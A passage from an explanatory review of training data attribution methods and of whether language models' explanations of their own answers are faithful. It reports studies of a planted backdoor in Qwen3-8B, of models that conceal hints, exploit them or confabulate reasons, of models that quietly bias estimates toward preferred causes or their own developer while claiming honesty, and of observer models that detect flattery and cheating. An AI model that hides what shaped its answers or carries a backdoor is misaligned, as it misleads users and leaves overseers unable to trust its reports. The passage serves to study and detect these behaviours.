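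Word order mattered more than Grosse and colleagues expected. They invented a first president of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much sentences about him influenced the model's completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that named the office before the man had a strong influence, but those that named him first had much less. Removing the office from the latter made no difference, so only the name had an effect. The pattern was similar in translation, where one set of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query, but putting the Mandarin first reduced it to 0.030. They caution that full training might generalise across word order in ways that influence functions miss.

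Several choices limit what these lists can show. The calculation covered only the feed-forward weights and a fraction of the training text. Many of the queries were answers from a larger assistant that had received further training, so the influence scores explain why the smaller models might give such answers, not why the assistant did. The researchers also left out texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these texts often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether the texts were errors or had influenced the model.

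Chang and colleagues later used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages in the training set of a model with 8 billion weights for the sources of its factual answers. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten passages ranked most influential stated the fact. Some other highly ranked passages contained only part of a name from the fact. When the model completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have based its answer on the first name.

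A keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the facts. For 84.5% of the facts, the search's top ten results included at least one such passage. But one further training step on a passage from TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for a passage from the keyword search. So a passage that supports an answer did not necessarily cause the model to give it, and the keyword search is better for finding evidence that a fact is true.

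### From one answer to a trait

Influence scores for a single answer also depend on its topic and wording, so they are poorly suited to tracing a general tendency such as flattery or malice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query's loss with the strength of a trait inside the model, measured as the activation along a direction in one layer that represents the trait, such as "evil". The query gradient becomes the gradient of that activation, while the inverse Hessian and training gradient stay the same.

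In one example, a model trained partly on malicious opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon from the black market. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all of it from the malicious half of the training set.

Kowal and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. A language model judged how evil the retrained model's answers were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest could also make a model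 far more evil than training on the full dataset.

Simpler versions drop the Hessian and most of the gradient calculation. Projection Difference measures how much further a training answer lies along the trait direction than the answer the model would have given. Vector Filter uses only the training answer, which makes it about 20 times faster than Concept Influence. It can give a high score to an answer that the model would have produced anyway, although training on such an answer would change little. On the faulty mathematics, which has no obvious connection with evil, it sometimes failed completely, but on a real collection of conversations it did best. Training on the 5% of the data that it rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full collection, and both gave a score of 67 for following instructions.

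All these versions require someone to choose the trait first, so they are better suited to tracing a known problem than to discovering an unknown one.

### Which part of the training image mattered

An influence score covers a whole training example and doesn't show which parts of it mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore apply an attribution method to the influence score. They measure the cosine similarity between the gradients of a training image and a query image, then calculate how this similarity would change with each pixel of the training image. The resulting heatmap over the training image depends on the query. When one training picture contained a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person for a query labelled "person" and the dog for a query labelled "dog".

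Koh and Liang had already used a similar derivative to sabotage an image classifier. They altered training images too slightly for a person to notice, retrained the classifier's last layer and checked whether its answer to a chosen test image changed. For 335 of the 591 test images it had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the answer.

In the horse network, the tagged horse (1, 1) raised the query's score by 7.5 for each unit of step size. For training photographs close to this one, the effect is x1 + 6.5·x2, as long as each pushes its own score with the same force. So although the training photograph was labelled "horse", the tag accounts for 6.5 of the 7.5 and the horse's shape for 1.

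## Do influence scores find the training data that mattered?

The obvious test of an influence score is to remove the training example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the predicted one. For simple models, the prediction is usually accurate. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found only small discrepancies for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Such a model has a single best solution, and training can reach it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition, and their loss may curve downwards in some directions.

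Bae and colleagues trained five neural networks on pictures of handwritten digits, then removed random pictures one at a time and retrained from scratch. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

### The quantity that influence functions estimate

Some of this mismatch comes from errors in the calculation, which treats the weights' response as linear and inverts the Hessian only approximately. In most networks, these errors were at most a tenth the size of the rest of the mismatch, which arises because influence functions and retraining measure different things. Retraining from scratch begins with fresh weights, while an influence function begins with the finished model. The influence calculation also adds a constant to the Hessian, which keeps the weights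 close to their trained values. If the original training stopped early, retraining may also include the effect of training for longer.

Suppose training of the one-number model for the values 1, 1 and 4 stopped at θ = 1, short of the minimum at 2. Removing the 4 and continuing to train would leave θ at 1, as though the 4 had no effect. But if the 4 stayed in the data, further training would raise θ to 2. The influence function at θ = 1 estimates the effect of removing the 4 as −1, the difference between those two outcomes.

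Bae and colleagues show that influence functions approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function. For a training example z, this gives the weights that minimise

(average mismatch with the trained model's predictions) − (1/n)·(loss on z) + (λ/2)·(squared distance from the trained weights)

The mismatch term treats the trained model's own predictions as correct, so the trained model minimises that term even if training stopped early. Subtracting the loss on z pushes the model to do worse on z, and the distance term keeps the weights from moving far. Influence functions therefore estimate how the trained model would change if it were made worse on z while its other predictions stayed much the same. For the five digit classifiers, the rank correlation between the influence estimates and this change was between 0.52 and 0.99.

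This is a good defence of the calculation, and forgetting may be the right thing to measure for finding mislabelled data. It is less useful to an author who wants to know whether a model trained without her book would have written the same passage.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example from thousands may have an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Park and colleagues therefore introduced a test with much larger changes, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

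1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output for the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs, then average it over many queries.

In the example with three values, the influence scores are −1, −1 and 2. The three subsets of two values have total scores of −2, 1 and 1, and retraining on them gives 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The LDS depends only on whether the total scores put the retrained results in the right order, so it is 1 here, even though the influence estimate for removing the 4 from the fully trained model was a third too small.

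Two models trained on the same subset will still differ, because their starting weights and the order of their examples differ. No influence score can predict this variation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give its effect on the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + v/R)

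R is the number of models trained on each subset, and v is the variance from chance divided by the variance from the choice of subset. The table applies this formula to a perfect method, using their median estimates of v.

| Model and data | v | Highest possible correlation, one model per subset | Highest possible correlation, five models per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
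| BERT, pairs of questions and sentences | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A low LDS on photographs may therefore reflect chance in retraining as much as faults in the attribution method. Vary and colleagues train at least two models per subset, measure how much the models differ and subtract that variance. On the photographs, correcting with two models per subset left less bias than averaging 20 models without the correction. But even a corrected score describes the average model that a dataset would produce. If one model gave an odd answer by chance, there may be no training example that explains it.

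The LDS also assumes that the effects of examples add up. If either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, only removing both has an effect, and the sum of two individual scores can't represent this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding individual scores can discard such joint effects, while directly predicting the result for a whole subset can preserve them.

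### Training with and without a pattern

Another way to test influence scores is to control what the training data contain. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text minus sentences containing the pattern. They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. For the questions that only the model trained on all the text got right, they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores contained the pattern or fact.

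The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. These are the results for the largest model trained on general text and for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

| Pattern or fact | Example | Share of the top ten, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
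| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

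To get these figures, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect statement ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the correct one. Someone investigating a real answer may not have such a pair, and for reflexives and words like "anymore", the researchers could not reliably find the pattern from the correct sentence alone.

The contrast also distorts the comparison with BM25. When "himself" is contrasted with "herself", only the pronoun differs, so BM25 finds sentences containing "himself", nearly all of which belong to the removed set. On facts, the contrast hurts BM25. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France" to match, so a sentence about France alone scores about as well as one that also mentions Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. This fits with Chang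 and colleagues' experiment, in which the keyword search outperformed TrackStar.

Many of the sentences without the pattern in K-FAC's top ten had related grammar, so they were not necessarily mistakes. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The results for facts are harder to defend. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", probably because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

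The experiment did not isolate facts well, though. Removing the relevant sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% of the 3,221 facts tested. The model trained without those sentences failed on 261 facts that the first model had learned, so it must have got about 160 right that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name can help the model answer other questions, for example because Warsaw no longer competes with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, so some of the 261 losses may be due to chance, and the removed sentences may not have taught the model those facts.

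### Why confident tokens disappear

Invented facts give a cleaner test because a model cannot have learned them anywhere else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model from China, on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value. They also taught it made-up rules for sorting objects. They then asked about each fact in new words and measured recall. If N documents taught a fact, recall is the share of those documents that rank in the top N.

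TRAK's recall on the functions fell from about 0.9 to under 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods never reached 0.35. The researchers also added distractors, which were documents worded like the question but about an irrelevant function. These reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's too. No gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unique names and the rules' distinctive words, which were clear clues that the gradient methods missed.

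Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the usual training loss is −log p. They compare this with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The derivatives with respect to p are −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) · gradient of the negative log-odds

The factor is 0.01 for a token with p = 0.99 and 50 times larger for one with p = 0.5. When a model has learned a fact well, it confidently predicts the token that states the fact, so this token contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient. Irrelevant tokens that are harder to predict contribute much more. Repeating a fact in more documents probably makes the model more confident, which may be one reason recall fell.

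For one document about a sorting rule, the names of the items got the highest scores under the usual loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds loss, the words that stated the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

Averaging over a whole document dilutes the important tokens further, so Yu and colleagues tried averaging only the ten highest token scores. They tested both changes on a simple dot product of gradients, with 50 documents per function and distractors:

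| Tokens counted | Recall with the usual loss | Recall with the log-odds loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all test conditions, using the log-odds loss and counting only the top ten tokens together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. A further test involved retraining the model and used FTRACE-TREX, an existing set of factual questions and documents. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the log-odds loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. Counting only the top ten tokens made little difference in this test, and it is hard to tell how many tokens to keep without known answers.

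The log-odds loss departs from the derivation of influence functions by dropping the factor of (1 − p). That factor correctly lowers the score of a document the model already predicts well, since a little more training on it would change very little. But the model may have learned a great deal from that document earlier in training. Dropping the factor may therefore make the score a better guide to where a fact came from, though a worse estimate of the effect of giving the document extra weight now.

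### Disagreement without error

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an influence score depends on three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training example, and how the model responds to that change. They tested this on a simple clothing-picture classifier whose training has a single best solution, so they could calculate the effects accurately. Ranking the training examples by the effect of one gradient step on each gave an order almost unrelated to the ranking based on the inverse Hessian, which assumes that the model settles at a new minimum. Two methods can therefore produce almost unrelated rankings and both be correct, because they assume different responses to the change.

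The choice of behaviour made a large difference in practice. Li and colleagues corrupted the labels of a fifth of 45,000 training photographs, then looked for the errors by ranking the training photographs by their influence on 5,000 correctly labelled photographs. The table shows how many of the top-ranked 10% had wrong labels. LiSSA is one of the iterative approximations that Koh and Liang used. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

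| Behaviour measured | TracIn | LiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 54% | 65% |
| Score of the correct class | 83% | 49% |
| Margin | 70% | 78% |

Removing TracIn's top 10% of training photographs and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points when the team used the correct class's score, but by only 1.06 points when they used the loss. Removing random photographs lowered accuracy.

They also planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, so that a trigger phrase in certain contexts made it give a wrong answer 80.9% of the time. When TracIn ranked the training examples by their influence on the answer token's score, 95% of the top 5% were poisoned. Removing the top 10% and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, with little effect on ordinary answers. This is strong evidence that the examples TracIn ranked highest caused the behaviour.

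Removal worked much less well in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used EK-FAC to find examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. One such example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The researchers selected 2.5% of the training examples and retrained four language models with those examples deleted or given double weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of those predicted. When the researchers instead kept the questions but rewrote the answers, the models declined much more or much less often, as intended. This effect was larger than that of rewriting random examples.

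They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B, an open model. Its score on a safety test called HarmBench was 0.841 before any changes:

| Change | Examples with the most helpful influence scores | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewriting them to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal did less damage than deleting random ones. The scores therefore failed to predict the effect of removing examples, although they identified examples whose answers were worth changing. The backdoor may have been easier to remove because only the poisoned examples taught it, whereas a model can learn to refuse from many examples.

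Methods that use different kinds of information also rank training examples differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 models, made by training seven language models on five tasks. The methods used gradients, internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings from gradients and from text embeddings had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The predictions were right more than 75% of the time only when both methods used the same kind of information, compared with 50% for guessing. These differences mean that a text search, though it takes less compute, cannot replace a gradient method. None of the comparisons involved retraining, so even high agreement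 would not have proved that the methods were accurate.

### What the scores are good for

Influence scores are most useful for choosing which training data a person should inspect. When most of the top-ranked examples are mislabelled, the list saves a lot of work, and its mistakes do little harm if someone checks each label. The same applies to poisoned data and to examples whose answers need rewriting. Investigators should measure the behaviour they care about, such as the score of a particular answer, because the loss on a whole response may not reveal it. Keyword search is still a better way to start looking for documents that state a fact.

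The evidence is too weak to justify using influence scores alone to divide payments among authors or blame a data supplier. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong attributions could lead to unfair compensation, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. When the stakes are this high, the better test is to retrain the model several times without the documents in question and several times without the same number of randomly chosen documents, then compare the results.

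## Can a model say truthfully why it gave an answer?

A user can ask a language model to explain its answer, which requires no gradients, retraining or access to the weights. The explanation is in plain English and usually sounds reasonable, but it may not describe how the model produced the answer.

Suppose a language model is given the horse network's answer for the photograph (0.5, 1) and explains it as "because it has the shape of a horse". This implies that removing the shape would change the answer. But f(0, 1) is 1 + 2 = 3, the same score as before, so the answer is still "horse" and the explanation is false, however plausible it sounds. "Because of the photographer's tag" passes the same test, since removing the tag lowers the score to f(0.5, 0) = 0.5. It still leaves out a lot, such as how faint the tag would have to be before the answer changed.

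The first systems to explain a network's answers in sentences learned to do so from text written by people. In 2016 Hendricks and colleagues used descriptions of bird photographs to train a network that justified its choice of species by mentioning visible features. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a label for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and an explanation of the label written by a person. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) cite e-SNLI in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* as an example of how researchers train models to explain their decisions. A model trained this way learns to give reasons that sound good to people, but they may not be the reasons for its own answer.

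### Reasons written before and after the answer

A rationale written after the answer cannot have influenced it. The model produces the rationale with new forward passes that take the question and the answer as input. It can therefore generate reasons that suit the answer without recovering what the earlier passes computed.

Reasoning written before the answer, or chain of thought, can affect the answer because each token becomes part of the input to later forward passes, but it doesn't necessarily report everything that influenced the answer. Thousands of units act at once in the forward pass that produces each token, and a short text can't describe them all. Training that rewards correct answers also doesn't specifically reward mentioning every influence on them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary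 nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, although they would keep using it for communication and monitoring.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested both kinds of text in one experiment. They asked three open models for lists, for example of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein appeared in that list more than 99% of the time. Then, before the model answered, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out. Some reasons were absurd (hatred of humans) and others mild (propagandists had misused his name). The written reasoning clearly affected the answers. Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the type of reason.

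The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the inserted reason was absurd, the models admitted its influence in only 1% to 18% of cases. When it was mild, the rate ranged from 14% for Qwen3-8B to 71% for Qwen3-235B. Most of the other replies gave confabulated reasons, such as a wish to represent a variety of scientific fields. The models didn't write the inserted sentences themselves, so these rates may not apply to ordinary reasoning, but they show that a fluent explanation given afterwards can have little to do with the text that produced the answer.

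### Planted hints

In most tests of written reasoning, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the option the hint suggests, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option always came first. The models' answers shifted towards the first option, but their reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which summarises these experiments, reports that when further training rewarded models for exploiting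 hints, they mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test with slightly more explicit hints on 12 open models, most of them newer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged influential hints in its reasoning least often (39.7% of the time) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). The number of weights a model used hardly predicted its rate. Models acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 54% of those attributed to a Stanford professor and 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice.

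The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how it is judged. Young mainly used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, which gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second procedure, which accepted certain keywords as proof of acknowledgement, gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to the wording of the hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. Young also ran each question without a hint only once, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

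The models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a user who read only the answer would usually not have learned about it. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Influences on the models of 2026

Planted hints are becoming less useful because recent models often ignore them, as Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Leakage*. A model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose. The researchers instead looked for cases where a model's own preferences affect an answer that should be neutral.

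In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that some money will go to a good cause or a bad one, depending on which side of a threshold the estimate falls. The researchers reversed the rule in other prompts and compared the estimates. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning starts at 54 million and moves through 52.6, 48 and 41 million to a final answer of 36 million, with repeated assurances that the estimate is honest. A Qwen model also chose a number that favoured the good cause, but this aim was explicit in its reasoning.

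More realistic questions gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in its developer, Anthropic, than when the user was considering OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose this. GPT models showed no such bias towards their developer on that question. The comparison between companies is not entirely fair, because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, and a model with weaker preferences has less to disclose. For closed models, the researchers mostly had to rely on summaries of the reasoning, which may omit an admission in the full text.

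How truthfully a model explains its answer also depends on where it got its information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models could learn the user's political leanings from a plain summary or infer them from material such as emails and browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an AI agent looks something up.

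When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Some of the unrecorded matches may be coincidences, because each question appeared with both preferences and an answer that ignored them would still match one. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the information.

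Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. They measured the share of all answers that matched the preference without saying so. With the instructions, the gap in this share between tool results and user messages shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models became less open about the user's messages.

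### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short account must omit something, and reasoning that omits a hint may still describe steps that affected the answer. When they replaced all of the reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% of cases in one. They also found that part of a hint's effect could reach the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

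They then sampled the reasoning repeatedly. The chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B would mention the professor hint was close to 90%. More samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the first result as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete, and they are right that a missing hint doesn't make every stated step false. But a user normally sees one sample, and if a professor's opinion decided the answer, an explanation that omits it will mislead her about what the model would have answered without it. The giraffe estimates are also harder to excuse as incomplete, because the reasoning included a denial of the bias.

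### Evidence that self-explanations help

Explanations do better when the test is whether they improve predictions. Mayne and colleagues applied their normalised gain to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions about heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects, and explained their answers. Five other language models, acting as observers, predicted how the original models would answer 7,000 similar cases. Except for the moral dilemmas, these cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features.

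Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. The normalised gain, which is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 37% across models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. By topic, the gain was largest for diabetes, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors but not most of them. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, while an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 78%.

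Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

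To test whether the explanations contained self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so about nine-tenths of it came from reasons that another capable model could have supplied. The small remainder appeared even in Gemma 3, which writes no separate reasoning to draw on.

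These results are compatible with the hint experiments. Hint tests select cases in which something improper changed the answer, while Mayne and colleagues mostly asked about features that a model has good reason to mention, such as a patient's chest pain. A model can describe its usual criteria well enough to help an observer and still leave out an unusual influence. Explanations can also help on average even if a minority of them are badly wrong.

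A false explanation can even improve an observer's predictions. If tags and horses nearly always appear together, the sentence about the horse's shape will help the observer predict the horse network's answers to ordinary photographs. It will fail on a photograph with a tag but no horse, but the observer may never see one. Changed cases from real data are realistic, but they can preserve the correlations that make a false reason look true.

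### Training models to explain themselves accurately

If models explain themselves badly because nothing in their training rewards accurate explanations, researchers can intervene on a model to find out what affects its answers, then train it on the results. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. When the larger of their two models judged the sentiment of tweets, hiding the word it named changed its answer 14% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. Hiding the words named in the training examples changed the answer only 30% of the time, because hiding one word is often not enough. Training on one form of explanation also improved others. For example, a model trained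 to name the most influential word became better at rewriting the text to reverse its answer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first published in November 2025, went further into the model. They trained models to describe what activates an internal feature, to predict what happens to the output when an activation is replaced with one from another input, and to predict how an answer changes when a hint is removed. The table shows how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right:

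| Intervention on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint from the question | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Replacing an internal activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

The model explained its answers better than another model did, but only after training. Before training, it predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change.

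The descriptions of features suggest that how similar the explaining model is to the model being explained matters more than whether they are the same model. A judge scored descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's features out of 100, and the model's own descriptions scored 76. Those from its close relative Llama 3 8B, which has nearly the same activations, scored 77. Those from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74, and those from Qwen3-8B scored 70.

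Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations could describe an earlier version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty that kept its ordinary answers close to the originals. The answers still changed somewhat. Where they did, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit users and 63% for refusals, although the training data described only the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

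Guo and colleagues then swapped activations between pairs of questions with hints. Swaps that moved the answer tended to move the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the trained explanations draw on some of the same internal information as the answers.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to misconduct. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the model's behaviour in its normal role as an assistant. They trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check, such as how the assistant would respond to a prompt or which hidden instruction had shaped its style. They tested it on new problems, including flattery, cheating on programming tasks and biased estimates like those for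 the giraffes.

Each method was scored on the probability that it would rate a case of misconduct as more suspicious than an innocent case, so guessing would give 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly and 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helped. When the observer reasoned before answering, it averaged only 0.823, even after further training to improve its reasoning. All these tests used questions with two possible answers, and the researchers did not check whether the observer's explanations in its own words were accurate.

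## Can a network's internal activations be put into words?

Researchers can take an activation from a model and have another language model describe it, instead of asking the first model to explain itself. The result is then unaffected by anything the first model would omit from its own account. But the description still comes from a language model, so it can contain confabulations.

### Labels for single units

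The simplest descriptions are labels for individual neurons. Šekrst and Geld recount how Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling in 2023 for GPT-2, an early language model. One model takes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a label for what they have in common. A second model, given only the label, predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token in a text. The label's score measures how closely the predicted activations match the actual ones.

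A label can score well by describing something that only accompanies the cause. Suppose the test photographs for h2 in the horse network are (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and two empty scenes, both (0, 0), which give activations of 1, 1.5, 0 and 0. The label "horse" predicts a response to the first two and none to the others. Its predictions have a 0.96 correlation with the activations, even though a horse's shape lowers h2. If the test also includes a tag without a horse, (0, 1), and a horse without a tag, (1, 0), the correlation falls to 0.10. Bills and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

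Sparse autoencoders give researchers features to label instead of neurons. They are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few features, not to make those features easy to interpret, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Pan and colleagues introduced the design in 2024, and Karvonen and colleagues extended it in 2025 with about a million training examples. The tasks in these examples included yes-or-no classification, predicting the tokens around an activation, and answering questions about system prompts.

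Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the activation enters the oracle, which is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the software adds the other model's activation, h, to the oracle's own activation, r:

new r = r + s · (length of r) · h / (length of h)

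The strength s is normally 1. The vector h is rescaled to the length of r, so only its direction matters. For example, if r is (3, 4) and h is (0, 10), h is rescaled to (0, 5), and adding it to r gives (3, 9).

Oracles are hard to evaluate because they can often reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. A test with secret words avoids this problem. Researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a word, such as "moon", without writing it. Torrielli and colleagues took activations from the user's prompt, before the model had given any hints, and asked the oracle for the word. With 20 possible words, an oracle that ignored the activations could be right at most 5% of the time.

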